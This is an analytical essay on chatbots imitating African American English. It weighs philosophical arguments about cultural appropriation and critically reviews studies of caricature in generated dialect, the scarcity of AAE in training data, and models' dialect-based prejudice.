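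Matthes's 2016 account limits the critics' case, since an imitation that lowers nobody's credibility is not harmful in his sense. He suggests that people seldom object when a chef cooks another culture's food because a dish rarely portrays anyone. The same is true of a stray "slay" in a photo caption, but a character like Liv does portray someone, as a film can. In a later reply to Nguyen and Strohl, Matthes added that appropriation can also be wrong because it manifests oppression, even if it doesn't make the oppression worse. Nguyen and Strohl found this too broad, since privileged people manifest oppression whenever the police treat them politely. Young (2021), in *New Objections to Cultural Appropriation in the Arts*, argued that neither side had made its case.

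### The user asked for it

Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph in AAE has little reason to complain when it writes one, and the exchange is usually private, so no one else has to read it. A private request does well on nearly every part of a test by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, which Gutmann (2026) describes in *'Cultural Appropriation'*. The test weighs the seriousness of an offence against the reasonableness of the conduct. An offence is less serious if unwilling witnesses can easily avoid it, or if they knowingly took the risk. The conduct is more reasonable if it matters to the person or to society, and less reasonable if there were better times and places for it or if the person acted out of spite.

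Young follows Feinberg in taking only profound offence seriously, meaning offence that strikes at people's moral convictions or sense of who they are, rather than irritation. He thinks even profound offence can be outweighed, for instance by an artwork's social value. Gutmann, who is even more permissive, puts the burden of proof on the accuser and says nobody in a pluralist society can have a right never to be offended, although he agrees that spreading stereotypes that lead to discrimination is harmful.

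However, a user's consent removes only his own complaints, and the argument needs more than that. If AAE speakers have a claim over their dialect, a user from outside the group can't waive it for them. The user also may not know what he has agreed to. If he can't tell good AAE from bad, he may ask for the dialect and get a caricature, which will misinform him about how other people talk.

The argument also doesn't cover a chatbot that uses slang unprompted or starts mirroring a user's speech without being asked. And a user's exchange with a chatbot stays private only until they use the text elsewhere.

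### A birthday toast

Suppose a White man asks a chatbot for a birthday toast "in Black slang" to read to friends at a restaurant. The chatbot writes, "Shout-out to my day one, who been holding us down since college. Love you for real, no cap."

He could have got much the same toast by asking for Gen Z slang, and then he could have said, as the teenager can, that he took the words for ordinary youth speech. But he asked for Black slang, so he doesn't have that excuse. On Jackson's definition, he is arguably inhabiting a Black persona while he gives the toast.

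McWhorter's published views suggest that he wouldn't mind the toast, which is affectionate and grammatically plausible. He would have more reason to object if it had misused habitual "be", as in "he be turning thirty today". Appiah would mainly ask what the guests are laughing at. The toast is disrespectful if the joke is that Black speech sounds funny at a nice restaurant, but not if they laugh because the birthday boy really has looked after them since college. The company, not the man, would be responsible for any exploitation.

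If a Black woman is among the guests, three facts count against the man on Feinberg's test: she didn't ask for the toast, she can't leave without making a scene, and he could easily have used his own English. But she is more likely to be embarrassed than profoundly offended, so on Young's view he has probably been tactless without doing anything seriously wrong, unless he used the N-word.

Matthes would look at how the toast affects what the other guests believe. One toast is unlikely to change how anyone hears Black speakers, though it might if the Black guest said that nobody she knows talks like that and a friend replied that the chatbot must know. Unlike the man, the company may supply thousands of such toasts, so a distortion too small to matter at one table could matter across all of them.

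On Nguyen and Strohl's account, the toast could be wrong even if its grammar were faultless, it contained no stereotype and no Black guest heard it. If AAE speakers had made it clear, with hardly any dissent, that they didn't want outsiders to perform their speech, the man would have a reason not to read it. But AAE speakers disagree about this, so he has neither gone against a settled wish nor received permission.

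Suppose instead that the user is a Black woman who grew up speaking AAE and wants the toast for friends who speak it too. The intimacy objection no longer applies to her reading it, because the practice is her own. An objection to the company might remain, since one member can't invite it in on behalf of the whole group. The risk of disrespect is also mostly gone, and she can strike out any line that sounds wrong. But if the company was exploiting the people whose writing it used to train the model in AAE, her being a speaker doesn't change that.

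Young thinks a stereotype is equally wrong when it comes from an insider, so her identity makes no difference to his judgment. On Matthes's account, it could even make things worse, because audiences often treat one member of an underrepresented group as speaking for all of it. If she read out a clumsy toast without correcting it, guests who don't speak AAE might trust it more because it came from her.

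Some AAE speakers are not Black. A White man who learned the dialect from his childhood neighbours would be using his own speech, but Blake's exemption for sharing GIFs covers only Black people. Nguyen and Strohl admit they have no general way to decide who belongs to a group whose boundaries are disputed.

All three may send the chatbot the same request. Unless it asks or guesses who they are, it has to treat them alike, so the person speaking has to know whether the words are theirs to say.

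## Whether the imitations are caricatures: generated dialect compared with real speech

People who don't speak African American English (AAE) can't tell whether a chatbot's imitation of it resembles how people talk. Researchers can check by comparing generated text with recorded speech. A caricature exaggerates a few recognisable traits and drops the rest, so it should use some features of the dialect far too often and others hardly at all. Some researchers have counted features in this way, and others have asked Black Americans to rate the output. The models look worse in the counts than in the ratings.

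### Counting the grammar

Dunlap and McCoy published the most detailed count in February 2026. They used Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2 27B, all fairly small models from 2024. Each model wrote 1,000 interviews in the role of an African American man or woman, as well as tweets in AAE on everyday subjects such as music, sports and friends. They compared these with 272 real interviews from CORAAL and about 111,000 real tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection of posts mostly from 2013 by users who seemed likely to use words associated with AAE.

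A program searched every sentence for seven grammatical features: habitual "be", the dropped copula, negative concord, perfective "done", "ain't", double comparatives such as "more happier", and multiple modals such as "might can". This table shows how many of every 10,000 sentences in the interviews had each feature.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
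| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Dropped copula | 355 | more than 355 | 291 | 633 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Multiple modals | 26 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Perfective "done" | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Double comparative | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Gemma's imitation comes close to the definition of a caricature. It used "ain't" three times as often as the human speakers did, but negative concord ("I don't never have no problems") only a little over a third as often. "Ain't" is probably the best-known nonstandard word in English and is easy to substitute for "isn't", while negative concord takes more knowledge of the dialect. Llama showed the same pattern, but less strongly. GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" in only about seven of its nearly 98,000 sentences and seldom used negative concord, yet the program detected far more dropped copulas in its text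 than in real speech.

Gemma and Llama also overused "ain't" after "it". Dunlap and McCoy listed the grammatical subjects that people most often used with each dialect feature, then measured how often the models used the same combinations. People said "he ain't", "she ain't" and "it ain't" at about the same rate. Gemma's rate for "it ain't" was roughly eight times theirs and Llama's was more than five times, but neither model produced a single "he ain't" or "she ain't" in the interviews. This gap is strange because life stories are full of other people. The models may have mostly learned set phrases such as "it ain't easy".

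The results for tweets were different. The figures are again sentences per 10,000. This table leaves out double comparatives and multiple modals because they were very rare in everyone's tweets.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Dropped copula | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
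| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Perfective "done" | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

Llama put "ain't" in nearly 9% of its sentences and used perfective "done" about five times as often as people did, but it hardly used habitual "be". GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people. Gemma came fairly close to the real tweets on "ain't", habitual "be" and perfective "done", but fell well short on the other two features. The models distort different features, and the same model's distortions vary with the task.

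Dunlap and McCoy conclude that the models usually underuse AAE grammar, a conclusion that fits their interview data better than their tweet data. They also state in their introduction that Llama used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people did. This doesn't match their table, where the figures work out to about 46% for the interviews and 10% for the tweets.

The shortfall in the interviews may reflect the prompt rather than a failure of imitation. The tweet prompt asked for AAE by name, but the interview prompt only described the speaker as African American and asked for natural conversation. GPT-4o-mini could evidently produce "ain't", since it used the word in more than 1% of its sentences in the tweets. When the prompt doesn't mention dialect, writing a Black woman's life story in mostly standard English at least avoids assuming that she speaks AAE. CORAAL is also a demanding comparison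 for such a prompt, because it records AAE speakers rather than a cross-section of Black Americans.

### How far to trust the counts

Dunlap and McCoy checked their program against about 500 sentences from CORAAL that they had labelled by hand. Its accuracy ranged from 96% for the dropped copula to 100% for "ain't". Accuracy is a poor measure for rare features, though, so these high scores are weak evidence that the program detects them well.

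The program counted dropped copulas in about 355 of every 10,000 sentences from people. A program that never detected a dropped copula would be right about the other 9,645 and would score over 96%. One that is 96% accurate makes about 400 mistakes in 10,000 sentences, more than the number of dropped copulas. If it missed 200 of the 355 and wrongly flagged 200 other sentences, it would report the right total, but more than half of the sentences it flagged would be false alarms. If it missed 50 and wrongly flagged 350, it would report 655, close to the figure for GPT-4o-mini. False alarms alone could therefore produce the whole gap between GPT-4o-mini and the people.

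There are signs that this happened. "Me" and "him" are among the most common subjects in the list of dropped copulas from CORAAL, though AAE speakers don't normally say "me tired" or "him tired". The program may have been catching phrases like "it made me tired", which are standard English. In the tweets, "hair" was the word that most often came before perfective "done", which suggests people were writing about getting their hair done. GPT-4o-mini supposedly dropped the copula in about 6,200 interview sentences, but never after "he", "she" or "they". People dropped it after "they" more often than after any other word on the list.

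The problem is worse for rarer features. Habitual "be" turned up in about 30 of every 10,000 sentences, so a sample of 500 would contain one or two examples. A 99% score on that sample shows that the program seldom reports habitual "be" where there is none, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the program finds habitual "be" when someone uses it.

The figures for "ain't" are the most reliable in the study because finding it only requires matching a word, and they include some of the largest distortions. A 3% error rate also can't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o-mini and the people on negative concord, 23 against 515. Gemma's and Llama's shortfalls on negative concord are less certain.

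Sentence length also complicates the comparison, because a longer sentence has more room for a dialect feature. Judging by the sizes of the collections, GPT-4o-mini's interview sentences averaged about 92 characters and the real ones about 60, if the figure for GPT-4o-mini counts characters as the others do. GPT-4o-mini's interviews had 79% more dropped copulas than the real ones per sentence, but about 16% more per character.

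Dunlap and McCoy drew ten random samples of 2,000 sentences to check whether their human figures were due to chance, and got similar rates each time. They describe these as samples from CORAAL, but the rates match those for the tweets. Whichever source they used, the check addresses only sampling error, because a program that mistakes "hair done" for perfective "done" will make the same mistake in every sample.

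Better detectors would help, but general-purpose language models cannot yet reliably replace existing ones. De Timmerman and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning look for AAE features. With basic instructions, about half of what each model reported was wrong. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* found that language models looking for habitual "be" and multiple negation were also influenced by unrelated features of the text.

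### The life stories

The content of a generated interview can also be a caricature. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews from each model and 250 tweets from each set. They found little of concern in the tweets, but the interviews often had the same plot, in which the narrator grows up poor, with a hard-working mother and gunfire or gangs nearby. One of Gemma's narrators said, "My daddy, well, he wasn't always around." The description of a neighbourhood in one of Llama's interviews included "Lots of poverty, gangs, crime." GPT-4o-mini's narrators got out through basketball ("It was an escape") or by joining the military.

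Some stories were warmer, with narrators who took pride in Black history or in their own way of speaking, or who mentored young people. These stories also tended to repeat one another, often in the same phrases.

Dunlap and McCoy also measured tone with VADER, a program that scores the emotion in a sentence from -1 to +1. The real interviews averaged 0.135, Gemma's 0.146, Llama's 0.160 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.260. Dunlap and McCoy say the models told stereotypical material in an extremely positive manner. The averages support this for GPT-4o-mini, whose share of positive sentences was almost 20 percentage points higher than in the real interviews, but Gemma and Llama were barely more positive than the people interviewed. An example of such material would be a story in which a boy loses his father to the streets, learns from the experience and gives back to his community.

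Thirty interviews are enough to show that the plots occur, but Dunlap and McCoy don't report how many contained an absent father or a gang. They also didn't count the same subjects in CORAAL, where some of the real speakers grew up poor and talked about it, or run the prompt for a White speaker. A model that has to fit a whole life into one interview might make anyone's story melodramatic, so a White narrator could also have had a drunken father and a football scholarship. Still, a reader who asked for several of these stories would come away with a very narrow idea of Black childhood, even if the model used habitual "be" correctly.

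### What Black American raters thought

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) instead collected 8,654 judgments from 228 Black Americans on text from GPT, Llama and Mixtral models, with real speech and tweets for comparison. Asking the models for the dialect without examples hadn't worked, so the prompts included passages of real speech from CORAAL, which was more help than Dunlap and McCoy had given.

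On average, the raters did not find the generated text mocking, except for Llama's tweets, which scored only slightly on the mocking side of the scale. Dunlap and McCoy also found the most "ain't" in Llama's tweets. The two findings may be related, although the studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of Llama. Sandoval and colleagues concluded that, with suitable prompts and examples, the models' output seemed about as authentic to their participants as transcripts of Black Americans speaking.

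This is the best evidence against the charge of caricature, because it comes from the people a caricature would insult. But even with an average rating on the acceptable side of the scale, a sizable minority could have felt mocked. A passage can also be inaccurate without mocking anyone.

The raters, who were Black Americans, also judged how strongly features of AAE marked each text. They rated GPT's interview passages as more strongly marked than the real speech, at 1.18 compared with 0.18.

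This could be a sign of skill. The raters recognised GPT's text as AAE, and might not have if the grammar had been wrong or the slang had come from a sitcom. Real speakers can sound unmistakably Black through pronunciation and intonation, without any dialect grammar, but a transcript leaves those out. A short text can convey a dialect only through its words, so GPT may have put the dialect into the wording, as a good novelist would.

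The higher score could equally be a sign of exaggeration. Even among friends, AAE speakers can go several turns without using any of the five features that De Timmerman and colleagues counted. A real speaker might say, "So we got over there and my cousin was already home", and a rater would reasonably give that a low score. A model that has learned what AAE is supposed to look like can get a high score by putting two or three features in every sentence. If the raters were scoring how much dialect a text contained, a score well above that of real speech means the text contained more dialect than real speakers use.

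The comparison with real speech is also shaky. The real tweets were meant to represent AAE, but they scored -0.57, which means that raters on average saw few features of the dialect in them. Short tweets often contain none, so the sample may reflect the format of tweets more than how AAE speakers write. Sandoval and colleagues list marks in the transcripts and the models' sensitivity to prompt wording among the study's limitations.

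Asking raters whether a text overdoes the dialect would separate skill from exaggeration better than asking how much dialect it has. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* did this for continuations of tweets. Its AAE-speaking judges called the ordinary continuations exaggerated far more often than those from models that the researchers had adjusted towards the dialect, even though the ordinary ones matched the writer's dialect less well. The judges also found the adjusted version more natural in 63% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 11%. So a model can use too little of a dialect and still exaggerate it, for instance by adding one conspicuous piece of slang to a sentence that is otherwise standard English.

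### "Tuh", "mah" and "wuz"

Sandoval and colleagues reproduce an exaggerated example from Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral. The model respelled ordinary words, writing "tuh" for "to", "mah" for "my" and "wuz" for "was".

| Spelling | What it records | Who talks like this |
|---|---|---|
| "wuz" | The usual pronunciation of "was" | Nearly all Americans |
| "tuh" | "To" without stress, as in "going to work" | Nearly all Americans |
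| "mah" | "My" with a flattened vowel | Many AAE speakers and many White southerners |

"Wuz" and "tuh" are eye dialect, nonstandard spellings of ordinary pronunciations, so they only make the speaker look ignorant. "Mah" records a real difference in pronunciation, but one that isn't specific to Black speakers. White actors imitating AAE in Hollywood comedies relied heavily on the same vowel.

None of the three spellings involves grammar. One way to test imitation dialect is to restore the usual spellings and see whether any dialect grammar remains. "Ah wuz goin' tuh mah mama's house" becomes "I was going to my mama's house", which is standard English. "My mama be at church when I come by" has no unusual spellings, so its habitual "be" remains. Most sentences from Klein and Cole's 1986 jive filter, which also wrote "wuz", would fail this test.

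Writers can respell words without mocking anyone. Zora Neale Hurston, a Black novelist and folklorist, used "tuh" and "mah" throughout the dialogue of *Their Eyes Were Watching God* (1937). Her characters' speech also has the grammar, idiom and wit of the Black Floridians she grew up among and later recorded, so much of its character would remain in standard spelling. A minstrel songwriter could also have produced the respellings, so a model that copies only those misses what sets her dialogue apart from minstrelsy.

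### When ChatGPT had to imitate its users

Earlier research was less reassuring than the ratings in Sandoval's study. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British, AAE, and the Englishes of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. These models are long out of date, but the study is still one of the few to compare a model's replies with and without an instruction to imitate.

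The researchers first sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each variety of English, with no instruction about style, and counted how often ten distinctive features of that variety appeared in the messages and the replies. For standard American English, the replies contained 78% as many instances as the messages. The figure was 72% for British English and 16% for Indian English. The AAE messages contained 63 instances and the replies contained two. In most of the less prestigious varieties, the remaining features were vocabulary, often a word that the model had repeated from the message.

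Then they told both models to match the style and tone of each message, and had native speakers rate the replies on five-point scales. Across the ten varieties, imitating the user raised GPT-3.5's scores for stereotyping by 9% and lowered its scores for understanding the message by 6%. Imitation also made the replies less formal, which some users might welcome.

GPT-4 was better at imitation than GPT-3.5. Its imitative replies scored 10% higher for understanding the message and were also warmer and friendlier, but they scored 18% higher for stereotyping. The increase was 14% for the eight less prestigious varieties and 39% for standard American and British English. GPT-4 apparently exaggerated whatever style it was told to match, and Americans and Britons noticed too. Models may therefore exaggerate AAE partly because they tend to exaggerate any style they imitate, and not only because of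 what they have learned about Black people. Even so, exaggerating AAE is more serious, because exaggerated British English doesn't recall anything like minstrelsy.

Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so their figures can't separate the effect of imitation on its stereotyping from that of other differences between the models. When GPT-3.5 replied in its normal style, speakers of the other seven less prestigious varieties saw more stereotyping than speakers of the standard ones did, but AAE speakers did not. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have worked on AAE in particular, though they had no evidence of this. The exception could also be due to chance, since each variety had roughly a dozen raters.

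The raters' comments varied as much as the scores. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", and another felt "like I was being stereotyped a bit". A Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply "slightly cringeworthy". An AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Another AAE speaker said that people who speak it adjust their speech to the situation and a chatbot can't, which left the replies "just a little...off".

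### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the models had in front of them when they wrote.

| Study | Models | Did the prompt ask for the dialect or style? | Real dialect in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap and McCoy, interviews | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 27B | No, only for a Black speaker | None | Little negative concord or habitual "be", and stock plots |
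| Dunlap and McCoy, tweets | The same | Yes | None | Some features overdone, others nearly missing |
| De Timmerman and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini | No | Five turns of conversation | Less dialect than people used |
| Fleisig and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Yes | One message from the user | More stereotyping |
| Sandoval and colleagues | GPT, Llama and Mixtral models | Yes | Passages from CORAAL | Mostly not mocking, according to raters |

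The most favourable result came from prompts that both asked for the dialect and showed the model how people use it. De Timmerman and colleagues supplied real conversation without asking for dialect, and the output contained too little dialect. Dunlap and McCoy's tweet prompt asked for dialect without supplying any, which left the models to work from a general idea of AAE. Fleisig's imitation prompt did both but got a less favourable result. However, it gave the model only one short message to imitate, and GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model. The model also had to answer the person it was imitating, and people may be quicker to suspect mockery when a stranger imitates their speech than when they read a passage of someone else's.

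These are guesses, since the studies differ in many ways. The most direct evidence that examples matter is that Sandoval's prompts failed without them. This also means that her team's results with examples don't describe what most users would get, since someone who types "make this sound Black" into a chatbot is unlikely to include an example such as an interview from Rochester.

Counts and ratings also pick up different faults. People reading a dozen tweets can't tell that habitual "be" appears at a tenth of its normal rate, but most would notice "ain't" in every other line. Counts ignore what a sentence says, so "He be robbing folks on Sundays" would improve a model's score because it uses habitual "be" correctly, whatever a Black reader thought of it. It can therefore be true both that models get the grammar badly wrong and that Black Americans mostly don't feel mocked by the output.

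Researchers also disagree about whether a chatbot ought to match recorded speech. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists about the grammar of national varieties such as Irish, Nigerian and Philippine English, but not AAE. For each feature in a standard reference database, the linguists judged how common it was and whether a chatbot should use it. Depending on the variety, they thought a chatbot should avoid up to 90% of the features. For example, all of them said that speakers often put "like" in the middle of a sentence but that a chatbot shouldn't.

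Allowing any documented feature to be used also produced bad imitations. An earlier system using the same database turned an American's question about tidying a linen closet into supposed Irish English containing "Thou have any tips". The Irish linguists called the "thou" archaic. Oh and colleagues' version used the Irish term "hot press" for the closet and the spelling "organise", and kept most of the grammar unchanged. Their system also applied features in proportion to how common the linguists said they were. A British speaker might say "I'll ring you" or "I'll call you", so the system replaced "call" with "ring" only some of the time. The raters found its output more natural than that of earlier methods in 98.8% of comparisons.

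If AAE speakers took a similar view, a chatbot that matched CORAAL's rate of negative concord could still strike them as overdoing it. The models' underuse of AAE grammar, which Dunlap and McCoy found, would then seem less of a fault, but their overuse of "ain't" would still be one. Oh's linguists were judging national varieties with less fraught histories in American entertainment, so it would be risky to assume that AAE speakers would agree with them.

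All of these results may be out of date. None of the published comparisons with real speech tested a model released in 2026, and current systems are far more capable than Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o-mini. Greater capability alone may not solve the problem, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at understanding dialect but worse on stereotyping. The newest model to produce AAE in any of these studies was Gemini 3 Flash, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used to translate tweets into standard English and back. Three AAE speakers judged whether a sample of the results sounded natural, and all three gave the same answer, whether yes or no, for 79.6% of them.

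## Where the stereotypes come from: training data, film and television

The most likely explanation for chatbots' overuse of "ain't" and repeated basketball stories starts with the scarcity of written African American English (AAE). People mostly speak the dialect, and many of its speakers switch to Standard American English when they write. Much of the AAE that does reach the web is performance, such as song lyrics, jokes, film dialogue and mockery by outsiders. Developers' filters then remove some of the remaining AAE from the training text. Post-training discourages insults and probably nonstandard grammar too. When a user asks for a Black character, the model uses the features that most strongly marked Black characters in its training text. Researchers have documented the early steps much better than the last one.

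### What the training text contains

In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 large, openly available collections of mostly English text that developers have used, or could use, to train language models. Most consist largely of web pages. The four biggest each held more than three billion documents, so the researchers took a 250-gigabyte sample of each.

To find African American English (AAE), the researchers used a program that others had trained on tweets. The program estimates how closely a text's wording matches that of African American Twitter users, whose race its developers had inferred partly from location. The researchers counted a document as AAE if the program rated AAE as more likely than any other variety it could identify.

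| Collection | A model trained on it | Documents flagged as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | OpenLlama | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | RoBERTa | 0.03% |
| C4 | T5 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 0.08% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | None named | 0.18% |

Even the highest figure is below two documents in a thousand. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, had about nine in a million. The companies behind GPT-4o and Llama 3 have not released their training text, so outsiders cannot run the same search on it.

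Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics then judged 1,054 of the texts from C4 and often disagreed with the program. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts it had rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the texts wrongly rated as AAE were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne. The shares in the table are therefore probably too high, although the program will also have missed pages that quote a few lines of AAE in otherwise standard English.

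The sources are hard to trace. Deas and colleagues could match only 5% of the texts to a list of popular websites, and most of those came from entertainment sites. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a hip-hop lyric. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since eight tokens can be as few as five or six words, but the search also missed any lyric that a fan had typed with different spelling.

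Song lyrics can contain authentic African American English. "None of my cars ain't rented", a line from the training dataset C4, uses negative concord, but it ties the grammar to boasting about cars, and nothing in the training text identifies it as a lyric. A model whose examples of negative concord came mainly from lyrics would be unlikely to use it in a grandmother's account of her church.

The judges thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features probably didn't come from native speakers, and 70% of those didn't look human-written. The rest, about 15% of all the AAE texts, seemed to come from people who don't speak the dialect. They include company posts on social media, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum comments, such as "Dat be that real deal Hip Hop!" The second looks like the common mistake of using "be" as a slang form of "is". A model trained on such comments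 learns this mistake along with the dialect.

The judges also rated about a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes, and 29% as inappropriate for a model to generate. The first figure is close to worthless as a measurement, because the judges agreed about stereotypes no more than they would have by chance. Their agreement score was -0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written the text. Deas and colleagues deliberately defined "stereotype" loosely because they wanted each judge's own view. They have strong evidence that AAE is rare in training text and often performed, but much weaker evidence about how much of it is demeaning.

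### What the filters take out

The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word on a list of mostly obscene terms. Deas and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had skipped this step and found that the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those flagged as AAE. The dropped copula was the most common AAE feature before filtering and became far less prominent afterwards. Still, the discarded pages included a larger share of texts that the judges found stereotyped or inappropriate, so the filter also removed some caricature.

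Newer filters are programs that score a page for quality, toxicity or language. The researchers tried 16 of them on web pages, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English (AAE) than standard English. A further test suggests that, within AAE, the filters are more likely to keep ordinary speech than caricatures. Given interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), tweets and hip-hop lyrics, 11 of the 16 were most likely to keep the interviews, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. This makes little difference in practice because hardly any such interviews are online. The researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filtering, and their results support that.

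### Prejudice when nobody mentions race

Scarcity can explain why a model gets the grammar wrong, but not why it would connect the dialect with laziness or crime. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured that connection in GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models.

They adapted the matched-guise test, which linguists have used since 1960. Listeners hear the same content in two accents or dialects and say what they think of each speaker. Since the content is the same, any difference in their answers comes from the accent or dialect.

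To test a language model, the researchers put a tweet in African American English (AAE) into an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers then did the same with a standard English version of the tweet and compared the probabilities. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version and 0.001 after the standard one, the model would associate laziness with AAE. They averaged these comparisons over 2,019 pairs of tweets and several wordings of the sentence.

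The adjectives came from surveys of American racial stereotypes that began in 1933. This table shows the five strongest associations in each case.

| Who or what answered | About whom | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | Writers of AAE tweets | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
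| GPT-4 | Writers of AAE tweets | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |
| GPT-4 | African Americans, named as such | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

The models' associations with African American English (AAE) most closely matched those in the 1933 survey and were more negative than any the surveys had recorded. In made-up trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 69% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62% when it was in standard English.

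The comparison with 1933 is less direct than it sounds, because the people surveyed answered an open question about a race, while the models produced adjectives for the writer of a tweet. Americans in 2012 also knew which answers would embarrass them. If they had judged the writers of the tweets, they might have chosen much worse adjectives than "loyal" and "religious". The gap between GPT-4's two lists is the more important result, and it doesn't depend on the surveys.

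### Retests on newer models

Newer models show the same prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Each text had a standard English version and an AAE version. The share of "yes" answers was lower for the AAE versions by 77 percentage points when the question was whether the tone was professional, 31 points when it was whether the writer was hireable, and 18 points when it was whether the writer was intelligent.

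Prejudice explains only part of the fall in "professional", since many AAE speakers would themselves write a work email in standard English. The fall in "intelligent", which 16 of the 19 models showed, is harder to explain without prejudice. But Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of features to 35 texts, and text made that way may contain more dialect than anyone would write.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used real tweets and found much smaller effects. They had ten open models judge the writers of 260 tweets as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. AAE raised the probability of negative adjectives by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, slightly less than what is usually called a small effect. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as whether the person liked red or blue, moved the probabilities almost as much.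 The effect was clearest in individual words such as "shady", which became 74% more likely for an AAE-speaking neighbour. Some of the other changes were noise, since both "dirty" and "clean" became more likely for a roommate.

The ten models were also much worse at predicting AAE than standard English, so unfamiliarity may be part of the cause. It can't be all of it, because when Hofmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the larger ones were better at predicting AAE and more prejudiced against its speakers.

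Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. All three models generally rated the African American English versions of the tweets worse than the standard English versions. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions at once, as it might be when ranking job applicants, the average effect grew by about half.

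These retests aren't fully independent of the study by Hofmann's team. Kondapally and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, and Abdullah and Orji drew their 260 from that set. The AAE texts are hasty tweets, while the standard English texts are translations by paid workers, so a model could mark down typing errors as well as dialect. But Hofmann's team tested whether a general bias against nonstandard text could explain their results, and concluded that it couldn't. They also found that single features, including habitual "be", were enough to bring out the stereotypes.

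### Why a model can praise Black people and disparage their speech

The usual explanation is that post-training corrects what human raters notice. If someone asks a model what Black people are like and it answers "lazy", any rater will mark the answer down, and training will make it less likely. But a rater who reads a reply to a message in AAE can't see which adjectives the model associates with the writer, so training does little to change those associations.

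Hofmann and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor, GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from -2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the rating of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from -0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of AAE, it went from -1.15 to -1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Human feedback probably caused the improvement, but the two models may differ in other ways that could explain it.

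Hofmann's team describe the trained models as hiding their racism. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests instead that the model fails to detect that race is involved. Its tests asked a model to pair the words "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant things. An unbiased model would choose "black" for the unpleasant ones half the time, but this model did so 64% of the time before post-training and 91% afterwards. It seems to have read the words as colours and so not applied whatever it had learned about racial fairness. With racial names in the prompt, the figure for trained models dropped to 39%. Dialect could also fail to trigger that learning, because a sentence like "he be working" doesn't mention race.

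Törnberg's results fit that account. All 19 models rated texts with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than the same texts with White names, and all 19 rated AAE texts as less hireable. Companies have had years of bad publicity about software that rejects applicants for having names like Lakisha, but very little about software that rejects them for using dialect features like habitual "be". However, 18 of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

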